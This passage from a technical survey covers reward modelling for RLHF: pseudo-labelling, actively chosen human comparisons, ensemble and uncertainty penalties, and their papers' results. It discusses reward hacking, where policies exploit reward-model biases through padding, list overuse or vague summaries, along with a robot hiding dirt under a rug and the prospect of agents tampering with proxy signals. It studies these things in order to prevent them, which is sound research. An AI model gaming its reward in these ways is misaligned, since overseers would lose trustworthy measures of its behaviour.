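Several papers try to make the guessed labels more reliable. *ConsistRM* (2026) combines the current guess for an example with the average of its earlier guesses, which steadies labels that flip from round to round. Averaging can't remove errors that repeat in every round, such as those caused by a model's preference for longer answers. *PerSPL* (2026), which learns a separate reward for each user, adjusts its confidence using real labels only and restarts the reward model from random weights before each round. This keeps guessed labels from being used to confirm one another, but a small set of real labels may include no long, poor answers and so fail to reveal a preference for length. For image generators, *DeDPO* (2026)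 proposes a training objective that corrects the bias caused by simply mixing AI-generated labels with human ones.

*MemReward* (2026) reports the least favourable result for ordinary self-training. It trained language models on mathematics and other questions, with real rewards for only 20% of the questions. Training on that 20% alone gave an average score of 75.67. Adding self-training with a confidence filter, much like SURF's, lowered the score to 72.55. MemReward's own method, which predicts rewards from similar questions and answers, reached 77.02.

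Even that gain of 1.35 points is modest. In a separate test on a smaller model, the researchers flipped each predicted reward with a probability of 50%, which made the predictions pure noise. The average score fell by only 1.01 points, so most of the performance did not depend on the predictions. Reasoning models can also use the majority vote among their own answers as a pseudo-label. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites evidence that training without real labels can collapse, or can reinforce a model's existing preferences.

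### Fixed data and the 2016 proposal

These methods come closest to the second approach on the 2016 list, which was to train the reward model on unlabelled episodes as well as labelled ones. They share the first two features of the proposal: a few labels that stand for the true reward, and real use of the unlabelled data. But the labels in the language-model experiments were ordinary comparisons from public datasets, not judgments made after hours of careful inspection.

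Only SURF chooses which pairs to have labeled. It sends the pairs on which its three reward models disagree most to the program that supplies labels, and uses the reward model's own predictions to label pairs when they are very confident. This uses labels efficiently, but it can miss errors that the models share. If all three confidently prefer a floor that looks clean but has dirt under the rug, the pair is unlikely to get a real label, and training on its pseudo-label reinforces the error.

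None of the methods learns to recognize when a proxy stops working, and most could not test whether an agent would tamper with one. SSRM and SSPO learn from fixed collections of text, and the 2020 robot arm learns from a fixed log, so the trained policy cannot change the data. With such data, a length bias is a model error that no agent is yet trying to exploit.

SURF differs because its unlabelled clips come from the robot that is training against the reward model. A robot that found the rug trick would repeat it, which would fill its record with clips of the trick and give the reward model more pairs to label in the robot's favour. Park and colleagues measured the true reward of the resulting policies, as the 2016 proposal requires, but the robot in their experiments had no signal it could falsify.

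## Choosing which answers people should compare

Ten answers to one question form 45 pairs, so 500 questions give 22,500 pairs, and a developer may be able to pay for labels on only a few hundred. SURF selected pairs on which three reward models disagreed. Researchers have tried this approach and several others for choosing the comparisons used to train chatbots.

### An early failure

When Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving wrote *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* at DeepMind in 2022, they knew of no earlier attempt to fine-tune a language model on actively chosen human comparisons. The possible saving in labor was large, since they estimated that 100,000 comparisons of summaries, at five minutes each, would take one person about four years of full-time work.

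They took 92,858 comparisons that people had already made between summaries of Reddit posts, and hid the answers. A program then drew 16 pairs at random, revealed the human label for the most promising one, and repeated this until it had 4,096 labels. They tested three ways of picking the pair:

- *Uncertainty sampling* takes the pair whose predicted probability is nearest 50%.
- *Variance* takes the pair on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most, much like the 2017 rule for robots and games.
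- *Thompson sampling* picks one member of the ensemble at random and takes the pair to which that member gives the highest reward.

None of them did significantly better than labelling pairs at random.

Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth. They could then measure an ensemble's error on each pair of answers and check whether its members disagreed most where its error was largest. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error.

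Gleave and Irving suspected the ensemble members were too similar. Every member began as a copy of the same pretrained language model and differed only in the random starting weights of its last layer and in which half of the labels it learned from. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) supported this view, reporting that shared pretraining data limits how diverse reward models can be. Gleave and Irving thought developers might need to pretrain several language models, or use ensembles with thousands of members.

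The experiment may also have been a hard test for active learning. The program could choose only among existing pairs of summaries, and newly written pairs might have been more informative. Summarising Reddit posts is a narrow task, so a random sample may already cover most of what there is to learn.

### What a near-tie can teach

A label teaches little when anyone could have predicted it. If one answer scores 5 points more than another, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a 99.3% chance of winning, and a label that confirms this hardly changes the reward model. With equal scores, neither outcome is predictable. Statisticians measure the difference with *Fisher information*. For one comparison, the information about the score gap is

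p × (1 − p)

where p is the probability that the first answer wins. This is 0.25 for a tie and about 0.0066 for a gap of 5, so one label on the tie narrows down the gap as much as 38 labels on the lopsided pair.

The formula leaves out what the reward model has already learned. Suppose the model predicts a 50% chance that an annotator will prefer the first answer in a pair, because it seems equally likely that 90% of annotators prefer that answer or that only 10% do. One label in favour of the first answer raises the probability of the 90% case to 90%. If the two possibilities are 60% and 40% instead, the same label raises the probability of the 60% case only to 60%, and becoming 90% sure which case is true takes about 25 labels on average. Uncertainty sampling treats both pairs the same as a pair on which people are known to split evenly, because the prediction is 50% for all three.

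Noisy annotators weaken the case for labeling near-ties in this way. If annotators choose at random three quarters of the time, a pair that careful annotators would split 90 to 10 splits 60 to 40 instead. If even careful annotators split 60 to 40 on a pair, its score gap is only 0.4, so a reward model that ranks it backwards does little harm and the pair is hardly worth 25 labels.

Gleave and Irving wrote that uncertainty sampling failed because their data was noisy. The noise varied greatly from pair to pair and was often large enough to hide the uncertainty that more labels could remove. Even after training on all the labels, their main reward model agreed with the human choice on only 62% of new pairs.

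### Balancing variety and closeness

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, returned to an older branch of statistics, experimental design, which studies which measurements are worth making. They apply it to the last layer of a reward model. The earlier layers turn each answer into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Write x for the difference between the features of two answers. The information that a set of comparisons gives about the weights is the matrix

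I = Σ p(1 − p) x xᵀ

where the sum runs over the comparisons and x xᵀ is the table of products of every entry of x with every other. The inverse of this matrix approximates the remaining uncertainty about the weights. Their rule, *D-optimality*, looks for the pairs that make the determinant of I as large as possible, which makes the range of plausible weights as small as possible.

Suppose a reward model has two features, detail and politeness, and a budget of two comparisons. If both pairs differ by one unit of detail and are equally polite, the determinant is zero, because neither label gives any information about politeness. If one pair differs in detail and the other in politeness, and each answer is equally likely to win, the determinant is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. If the politer answer instead has a 95% chance of winning, the determinant falls to about 0.012. The rule therefore favours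 pairs that differ in varied ways and have uncertain outcomes.

These two aims can conflict. With a single feature whose weight is 1, the score gap is the feature gap, so the information about the weight is the gap squared times p(1 − p):

| Score gap | Chance that the better answer wins | Information about the gap | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.197 |
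| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.420 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.407 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.166 |

With only one feature, comparing two answers that tie is useless because they have the same feature value. The best pair has a score gap of about 2.4, at which people pick the better answer 92% of the time. With several features, pairs are especially useful when the answers differ a lot but score about the same, as when one is detailed but rude and the other is brief but polite.

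There are far too many possible sets of pairs to check them all for the best one. Shen and colleagues instead estimate how much removing each pair would lower the determinant for the whole pool, and keep the pairs with the largest effect. This takes little computing, so a system could pick pairs while a user waits.

They compared eight selection methods on three language models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters, using prompts from Anthropic's collections of helpful and harmless conversations. D-optimality, and a version that also takes earlier labels into account, gave the best and most stable results. Reward models trained on the comparisons these two methods selected ranked 500 answers to a prompt more accurately and picked better ones from among them. Both methods also improved with smaller batches of labels and retraining after each batch.

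Every label in these experiments came from an existing reward model, which matters most for one of the main findings, that comparisons *across prompts* usually save labels. In these comparisons, the annotator compares an answer to one question with an answer to a different question. All the selection methods gained from this, and uncertainty sampling gained most. One likely reason is that there are millions of pairs to choose from instead of 22,500. But a reward model can score a cake recipe and a tax calculation separately and compare the scores. A person would have to decide what it means for the recipe to be better, and might answer less consistently.

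### Pairs whose winner is still in doubt

Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that D-optimality is the wrong objective. It reduces uncertainty about the weights in general, whereas they want the reward model to pick the right winner in every pair. A reward model's estimate of how much better one answer is can be very uncertain even when there is little doubt that it is better.

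Their practical rule gives each pair an estimated score gap with a confidence interval, and computes

remaining uncertainty = half-width of the interval − |estimated gap|

It then requests a label for the pair with the highest value. If the value is negative, the interval lies entirely on one side of zero and the winner is settled. Here is how three rules would choose among three pairs:

| Pair | Estimated gap | Half-width | Remaining uncertainty | Which rule picks it |
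|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | Widest interval |
| B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | Zhao and Jun's rule |
| C | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Nearest to a tie |

The rule therefore skips a pair of nearly tied answers once the reward model has estimated the gap between them precisely, which avoids the main fault of uncertainty sampling.

In theory, Zhao and Jun's rule can need far fewer labels. Suppose there are d unrelated pairs, where all but one have a gap of 1 and the last has a small gap ε. A rule based only on the width of the intervals spreads its labels almost evenly, so it needs on the order of d/ε² labels to settle every pair. Zhao and Jun's rule drops the easy pairs early and needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

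For a second, more elaborate algorithm, Zhao and Jun prove a general limit on the number of labels. The main term depends on

ρ* = min over allocations of max over pairs of (variance of the estimated gap) / (true gap)²

An allocation divides the labels among the pairs. The pair with the worst ratio of variance to squared gap determines the total number of labels, and the best allocation makes that ratio as small as possible. There is also a proof that no method with the same guarantee can do much better on the main term in that total. Apart from logarithms, this term may exceed the theoretical minimum by a factor of about 1.2 if no true gap is larger than 2, or about 19 if gaps reach 5. The proofs assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that no pair is an exact tie.

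Getting every pair right means settling even very small gaps between answers. A gap of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 labels to settle, and settling it only stops the model from picking an answer that is worse by 0.01. Zhao and Jun defend the goal by arguing that a reward model should rank all answers correctly, not just find the best one. For training a policy, though, large mistakes matter more than small ones.

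The simpler rule also did well on real human labels from Anthropic's dataset, where it gave more accurate reward models than random choice, uncertainty sampling and D-optimality, averaged over 50 runs. D-optimality did well early on but then stopped improving, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and almost caught up. When the reward models picked the best of eight new answers, those trained with the simpler rule did best at each labelling budget, but some differences were within the margin of error.

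This result and Gleave and Irving's failure both come from human comparisons, so using real annotators doesn't always make active selection fail. Zhao and Jun's method may have worked because they kept the language model fixed and trained only a weighted sum of its features. They could then estimate uncertainty directly with a statistical formula instead of inferring it from disagreement among nearly identical models. No experiment has tested this explanation.

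### Labels that help the policy

A more accurate reward model is useful only if it leads to a better policy. Li and Yan (2025) show in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that a method can keep requesting labels without gaining the information needed to improve its policy.

In their example, answer A has a reward of 1, and the only other possible answers, B and C, have a reward of 0. The method they criticise favours answers whose advantage over a fixed reference, here A, is uncertain, and it draws both answers in each comparison from its current policy. If it has not yet tried A, the advantages of B and C over A are uncertain, so it produces B and C for the annotator to compare. The label gives no information about A, and the same thing happens in the next round. Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 16%, this continues for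 a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards divided by the strength of the KL penalty. If that ratio is 10, the number is about 11,000. They propose drawing one answer from the current policy and the other from the previous one.

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, remove the separate reward model altogether. They build on *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons directly. DPO treats a constant times the logarithm of

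(probability of the answer now) / (probability under the starting model)

as the answer's reward, and adjusts the language model so that preferred answers get higher rewards than rejected ones. The uncertainty that matters is then the language model's own.

To estimate how much a new label would add, ActiveDPO calculates how the reward gap between two answers would change with each of the model's parameters. This list of numbers is called the gradient. If earlier labelled pairs had similar gradients, a new label would add little information, so the method picks the pair whose gradient is least like those of the pairs already chosen. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure as a bonus that steers the policy towards kinds of answers that few past comparisons cover.

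A full gradient has one entry for each model parameter, so Lin and colleagues calculate it only for a small set of added parameters and compress the result to 8,192 numbers. They also scale all gradients to the same magnitude, because otherwise an answer's length would affect how likely it is to be selected.

In each round of their ActiveDPO tests, Lin and colleagues generated three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 3,000 pairs, and requested labels for 50 pairs. ActiveDPO produced higher average rewards than random choice and two earlier selection methods, on three language models and two tasks. One of the earlier methods did worse than random choice on Llama-2. Lin and colleagues expect the differences between methods to shrink on very noisy data and with larger models, so it is harder to predict how much today's systems would gain.

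Here too, a reward model supplied the labels. The same reward model also scored the results, so a language model that learned to exploit the reward model's quirks would have scored high.

In another experiment, they trained two versions of the same language model on different examples, and then trained each version on three sets of comparisons. The set that gave the best results for one version gave the worst for the other. Labels that an active learner chose for one model may therefore be a poor choice to reuse for its successor.

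### A tenfold saving at Google DeepMind

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports by far the largest saving. The researchers trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma language model on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt.

A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on real human feedback made these comparisons in place of human annotators. For each pair, it scored both answers, converted the scores to a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, and picked a winner at random with that probability, so the labels contained noise.

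Asghari and colleagues compared four ways of training:

1. *Offline* training collects all the comparisons on answers from the starting model, fits a reward model and then trains the policy against it.
2. *Periodic* training does the same but collects new answers from the improved policy after every 25,600 comparisons.
3. *Online* training updates both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons.
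4. *Information-directed exploration* is online training that also chooses which answers to compare.

Online training had a known problem: after a certain number of batches, performance collapsed. The researchers prevented this with what they call an *affirmative nudge*. For each answer, the policy update uses the signal

p − ½ + ε

where p is the predicted probability that the answer beats its rival and ε is a small positive number. Suppose p is 0.7 for one answer and 0.3 for the other. Without the nudge, the signals are +0.2 and −0.2, and they cancel out. With ε = 0.05, a value chosen here for illustration, they are +0.25 and −0.15, so on balance training makes the model's own answers more probable. Asghari and colleagues do not explain in detail why this works. One plausible reason is that lowering the probability of a bad answer moves probability to other text, some of which may be worse.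 Reducing the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the model also avoided the collapse, but gave poorer results.

To choose comparisons, the researchers extended the reward model into an *epistemic neural network*, which gives a range of scores for an answer instead of one. They added 100 small ensemble members that share the main model's layers and increase its size by less than 5%. Each member combines a network with fixed random weights and one that learns from the labels. On answers like those already labelled, the trainable part learns to offset the random part, so the members give similar scores. On unfamiliar answers, the random parts still make the scores differ. This provides some of the diversity that Gleave and Irving found missing, even though all the members share one pretrained model.

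For each prompt, the policy writes 16 answers, which form 120 pairs. Each ensemble member predicts a winner for every pair, and the annotator receives the pair on which the predicted probabilities vary most across the ensemble. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The predictions varied least on "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, and most on "positive" and "Neutral.", where a label shows which reading of the comment is right. The first pair is also a near-tie, but labeling it would be useless, and choosing by variance avoids it.

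Information-directed exploration with fewer than 20,000 comparisons matched the performance of offline training with 200,000. Performance here means how often the simulated annotator preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts.

It is hard to say how much of this tenfold saving comes from the choice of comparisons, because online training without that choice and periodic training also did much better than offline training. Asghari and colleagues plot all four methods but do not measure each one's share of the saving. They do rule out the more complex last stage of the information-directed version's reward model as an explanation, since giving the other methods the same stage did not improve them. For a developer who already collects new comparisons during training, the benefit of choosing them is smaller than tenfold.

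The paper also mentions a saving of 1,000 times, which is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)

to each method, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants. They extended the curves to predict that a million labels with the new method would match a billion with offline training, though they had run neither method beyond about 200,000. The prediction depends heavily on b, which sets how quickly each curve rises. To go from a tenfold saving at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold saving at a million, b must be roughly twice as large for the new method as for offline training. If the saving grew only with the square root of the number of labels, it would be about 70 times at a million.

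Even the tenfold figure needs to be confirmed with human annotators. The simulated annotator follows exactly the Bradley–Terry formula that the reward model assumes. People get tired, disagree with one another and have consistent biases, and the pairs on which an ensemble disagrees may also be the ones people find hardest to compare. The simulated annotator also judged the final answers, so any error in its preferences would have gone unnoticed. Independent checks will be difficult because some of the details needed to reproduce the results were deliberately left out of the paper.

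### Queries in the 2016 proposal

The 2016 proposal included a variant in which the learner chooses which labels to request, and the methods here deal entirely with that choice. But as in the 2017 experiments, the number of questions is fixed in advance, and the methods choose only which pair of answers to ask about.

The methods also search a narrower range of situations. Requesting labels helped the cleaning robot because it could pick out the one evening in 200 with a stray phone. Asghari and colleagues take prompts in random order and select only which answers to compare, leaving the selection of prompts to future work. A harmful answer that the policy writes once in a thousand attempts has a 1.6% chance of appearing among 16 answers to a prompt. If it doesn't appear, the system can't request a comparison that includes it.

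The methods lack the other safety features. Their labels represent quick comparisons rather than careful inspections. No method learns which easily obtained signals predict a careful judgement, and none lets the policy tamper with such a signal.

Researchers usually report success per label, but Christiano's formula also counts episodes. If each answer is one episode, random selection uses two episodes per label and ActiveDPO uses 60. If a label counts as much as 1,000 episodes, the totals per label are 1,002 and 1,060, so ActiveDPO has the lower overall total if it saves more than about 5% of the labels. If each answer is a long piece of work by an AI agent, and a label counts as much as only ten answers, the totals are 12 and 70, and ActiveDPO has to save about 83% of the labels. The Google DeepMind method does better on this measure. As described, it writes about 32 answers per label,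 or 640,000 for 20,000 labels, while offline training writes about four per label, or 800,000 for 200,000 labels.

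## Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

When several reward models disagree about an answer, a developer can pay someone to judge it. The developer can also lower the answer's reward, which requires no new labels and teaches the policy to avoid answers that the reward models can't score reliably. This penalty is meant to prevent the kind of failure that Ibarz and colleagues saw in Atari, where new agents found errors in frozen reward models.

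### Three ways to combine reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, were the first, as far as they knew, to use an ensemble for this purpose in training language models. One of them, David Krueger, had earlier worked on agents that pay to see their rewards. They compared three rules for turning the scores of several reward models into one reward:

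- The *mean* rule takes the average score.
- The *worst-case* rule takes the lowest score.
- The *uncertainty-weighted* rule takes the mean minus λ times the variance. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose three reward models score two answers, and λ is 1:

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
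|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Y | 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The mean rule picks X, and the other two pick Y. If the score of 0.1 that one reward model gave X reflects a real flaw, Y is the better choice. If that low score is a mistake and X is worth about 0.85, the two cautious rules have rejected a much better answer.

The weighted rule's choice also depends on λ. The rule picks X when λ is below 0.8 and Y when it is above. Coste and colleagues used 0.5 in some of their main tests. The threshold depends on the scale of the scores. If every score were ten times as large, the variance would be a hundred times as large, and the threshold would fall to 0.08.

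### Tests with a stand-in for people

Coste and colleagues measured overoptimisation with a setup devised by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, in which a large "gold" reward model serves as the true reward. Smaller reward models learn from the gold model's labels, and the policy trains against the smaller ones. The gold model can score any answer, so the researchers can see when the policy starts to get worse without having people judge answers throughout training.

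The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the smaller reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. A language model wrote two answers to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model picked the better one. In one version of the data, the researchers flipped 25% of these labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Each ensemble normally had five members, all trained on the same data. They differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer and the order of the examples.

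One test used *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy generates n answers and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. With n as high as 12,500, even a rare error in the reward model has many chances to affect which answer is selected. With reward models of 44 million parameters, the ensembles scored up to about 30% higher than the average single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. Those percentages are hard to interpret, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores, while a percentage also depends on where zero is set. The shape of the curves is clearer evidence, showing no overoptimisation for the worst-case and weighted rules with either set of labels, but some for the mean rule with noisy labels.

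In reinforcement learning, which was a harder test, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and the resulting policy was considerably worse.

Disagreement among the five members helps explain these results. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times during training under the mean rule, but only about 20% under the weighted rule. A policy trained on the mean evidently drifts towards answers that some members score too highly, and the penalty mostly stops this. Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but adding a fifth member helped little.

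Random label flips are a mild form of error, however, because they favour no particular kind of answer and so are likely to cause different errors in different reward models. But human annotators can share a preference, such as one for long answers, and every member of the ensemble will learn it. Coste and colleagues also kept their reward models fixed while the policy trained, so they left open whether ensembles help as much when people keep supplying new labels.

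### Errors that every member shares

Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues at Google tested ensembles on real human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*. To find out how much the members' shared pretraining matters, they pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They turned each one into five reward models, which gave them 25 per task and size. They could then build ensembles with and without shared pretraining.

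Eisenstein and colleagues first had to give the reward models a common zero point. Suppose one member of the ensemble scores two answers 3 and 1, while another scores them 102 and 103. The members disagree about which answer is better, but the worst-case rule would always use the first member's scores and ignore the second's. To prevent this, the researchers added a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

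The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. At the middle size, their accuracy on pairs of Reddit summaries averaged 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 summaries, they gave their highest scores to different summaries more than half the time. Two reward models can therefore do equally well on a test set and still train very different policies.

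At the largest size, best-of-n sampling with a single reward model produced summaries that beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time, as scored by a still larger reward model. An ensemble with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and one with separate pretraining raised it to 90%. Separate pretraining also helped in reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues trained one policy at each of several KL penalty strengths. In many cases with shared pretraining, the policies that moved furthest from the starting model got lower scores from the larger reward model than policies that stayed closer. With separate pretraining, this happened only when the ensemble's members were the smallest size.

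A separate evaluation, judged by a language model that wasn't trained on the same preference data, found more overoptimisation. A judge trained on the same comparisons as the reward models may share their mistakes. The gold model of Coste and colleagues avoids this problem only because the experiment defines the gold model's preferences as correct.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for exploits that even the ensembles of separately pretrained models rewarded. In the human data for a chat assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original posts. When the training rewarded factual accuracy in news summaries, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains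 fewer claims that could be wrong.

If three members score a padded answer 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86, its mean score is 0.88, its lowest score is 0.86 and its variance is close to zero. It would rank above both X and Y under all three rules in the table above.

Adding more members to an ensemble doesn't remove the error they share. Suppose each member's error has a shared part with a standard deviation of 0.3 and an independent part with a standard deviation of 0.4, which gives a total standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging five members reduces the total to about 0.35, but no number of members can bring it below 0.3. The members' disagreement reflects only the independent part, so it can't be used to detect the shared part.

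Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from their training data. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy away from that data, where all the ensemble members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that other methods could fail similarly, including the epistemic neural networks that Asghari and colleagues later used to choose comparisons.

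This also limits what ensembles that use less computation can achieve. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several kinds, including ensembles that share all but their last layers and a single model made by averaging the parameters of several models. Members built on the same pretrained model are likely to share more of its errors.

In these tests, the choice of rule mattered less than whether the members were pretrained separately. The mean usually matched or nearly matched the best rule, and the minimum was generally worse. This seems to contradict Coste and colleagues, who found that the mean allowed overoptimisation when labels were noisy. The results may differ because the errors were of different kinds. A cautious rule helps when one member overrates an answer that the others score correctly, which is more likely with random label noise than with a bias that all the members have learned.

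### Penalising distance from the training data

Eisenstein and colleagues recommended methods that measure how far an answer lies from the preference data. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose one in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. Their reward model also learns which *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a language model writes one at a time, tend to come next in its training data. If the policy writes a token that this data doesn't support at that point, the method gives it the lowest possible value. Supported tokens keep their usual value, whereas a KL penalty affects anything that the starting model was unlikely to write.

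To check the idea, Dai and colleagues compared a reward model's judgements with those of a gold model. The two agreed on 75.9% of pairs when the policy's answers contained only supported tokens, but on 58.1%, not much better than chance, when the answers included unsupported tokens. Such answers became more common as training went on.

The method doesn't rely on disagreement, so it could catch an error that all members of an ensemble share. It may still miss the overuse of lists, because lists made up 8% of the human data and each of their tokens may well have support. A test of individual tokens isn't designed to detect that a policy uses a familiar format too often. The restriction also rules out good answers of a kind no one has yet labelled.

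### A reward model that predicts a range

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) replaces the ensemble with one reward model, trained on ordinary comparisons, that outputs a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer. To predict whether a person prefers answer A to answer B, the model averages the Bradley–Terry probability over a normal distribution of score gaps with mean μ(A) − μ(B) and variance σ(A)² + σ(B)². If A's mean score is 2 points higher and both standard deviations are zero, the predicted probability is 88%, as in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. If both standard deviations are 2, it falls to about 73%. Training reduces the standard deviations when the model predicts a comparison correctly and increases them when it is wrong.

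They do not use σ directly as the penalty, because a wide range matters less when the means are far apart. Instead they measure how much an answer's range of scores overlaps with those of other answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two answers with σ = 1 and means 2 apart have an overlap of about 0.61, and with means 6 apart the overlap is about 0.01. The reward for the policy is then

μ − 10 × (average overlap with up to a million recent answers)

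Under this formula, an answer whose mean is far above the others' overlaps with few of them, so it gets a small penalty unless σ is also large. A padded answer with a very high score and a small σ would therefore get almost no penalty.

The penalty also covers noise in the labels, which is a different problem from a lack of data. When Sun and colleagues flipped some of the training labels, their measure of uncertainty rose until half the labels were wrong and then fell, as it should, because labels that are nearly all flipped are consistent again. An ensemble's disagreement did not follow this pattern. But if supervisors are evenly split over neat piles of paper on a desk, the average verdict may still be well known, and penalising the piles would make a robot avoid them without preventing any exploitation.

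The test more relevant to protection against overoptimisation used unfamiliar material, including mathematics, legal questions and text in Chinese and Japanese. The new model's uncertainty was clearly higher on this material than on ordinary chat, while the ensemble's was about the same on every kind of material.

Sun and colleagues then trained a three-billion-parameter policy against several reward models, including five-member ensembles using the three rules of Coste and colleagues. A language model compared the policy's answers with GPT-4o's. Before this training, the policy won 14.6% of these comparisons.

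| Reward model | Training steps to the peak | Win rate at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 640 | 49.1% |
| Ensemble, mean | 896 | 47.0% |
| Ensemble, worst case | 896 | 50.3% |
| Ensemble, uncertainty-weighted | 896 | 47.8% |
| Sun and colleagues | 960 | 54.7% |

The ensembles delayed the decline but hardly improved the best policy, and two made it slightly worse. The new model raised the peak by 5.6 points over a single reward model, without requiring the fivefold computation of an ensemble. Its 64-step lead over the ensembles is less meaningful, because all the step counts are multiples of 64 and the two peaks may be only one evaluation apart.

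The new method delays overoptimisation but does not prevent it, so developers still need to know when to stop training. Here the judge's verdicts showed when performance peaked. The weight of the penalty also matters. With a weight of 0 instead of 10, the policy did about as well as with an ordinary reward model, and with a weight of 50 it failed to learn a stable strategy.

### Reducing the influence of unreliable scores

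An uncertainty penalty lowers an answer's reward when its score is uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead reduces how much an uncertain score can change the policy, whether the score would make the answer more or less likely.

Their method modifies *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and gives each one an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more probable and answers with negative ones less probable.

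Pan and colleagues illustrate the danger with four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8, while a long one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20. The four answers average 9, so the good answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the bad one gets +1.66.

One method for finding unreliable scores trains the reward model to predict a range for each answer, then adjusts the ranges by *conformal prediction*. This technique sets aside some scored answers, here a fifth of the training data, and makes the predicted ranges wide enough to contain about 90% of their real scores. A new answer's score will then fall within its range at least 90% of the time on average, if the answer comes from the same source as those set aside.

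The width of an answer's range gives an estimate of its noise variance. Subtracting the group's average noise variance from the variance of its rewards leaves the *signal* variance, which is an estimate of how much the answers really differ. The new advantage is

signal / (signal + noise) × (reward − average) / √signal

In the example, the variance of the four rewards is about 44. If the noise variance is 100 for the bad answer and 4 for each of the others, the average noise variance is 28, which leaves 16 for the signal. The bad answer's advantage then falls from 1.66 to 0.38, but the good answer's advantage goes from −0.15 to −0.20. Training still discourages the good answer because the formula uses the ordinary average, which the bad answer's score of 20 has pulled up.

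The main experiments test only whether the reward model's uncertainty estimates identify its more reliable predictions. On three datasets, Pan and colleagues kept the half of the answers with the lowest estimated uncertainty and measured how much of the variation in the answers' scores the model explained. It explained 54%, 79% and 99%, compared with 36%, 56% and 85% for an ordinary model on a random half. The best rival methods were 1.6 to 3 percentage points behind.

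Pan and colleagues say in the abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but they trained no policy in these experiments. Conformal prediction's guarantee also requires new answers to resemble the data used to set the ranges, and policy training moves the policy's answers away from that data. The paper lists severe shifts of this kind as a limitation and leaves broader tests of policy training to future work.

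### One formula behind the three rules

In the same month, June 2026, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that the mean, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules are all versions of one expression:

effective reward = −β × log(average of exp(−r/β))

The average is over the possible rewards r for an answer, such as the scores from an ensemble. In the derivation, an adversary can make low rewards more probable but incurs a KL penalty for changing the distribution. When β is large, the penalty is so high that the adversary leaves the distribution unchanged, which gives the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can move all the probability to the lowest score, which gives the worst case. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the expression equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the weighted rule with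 λ = 1/(2β).

For answers X and Y from the first table, it gives:

| β | Matching λ | X, full formula | X, weighted rule | Y, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.49 |

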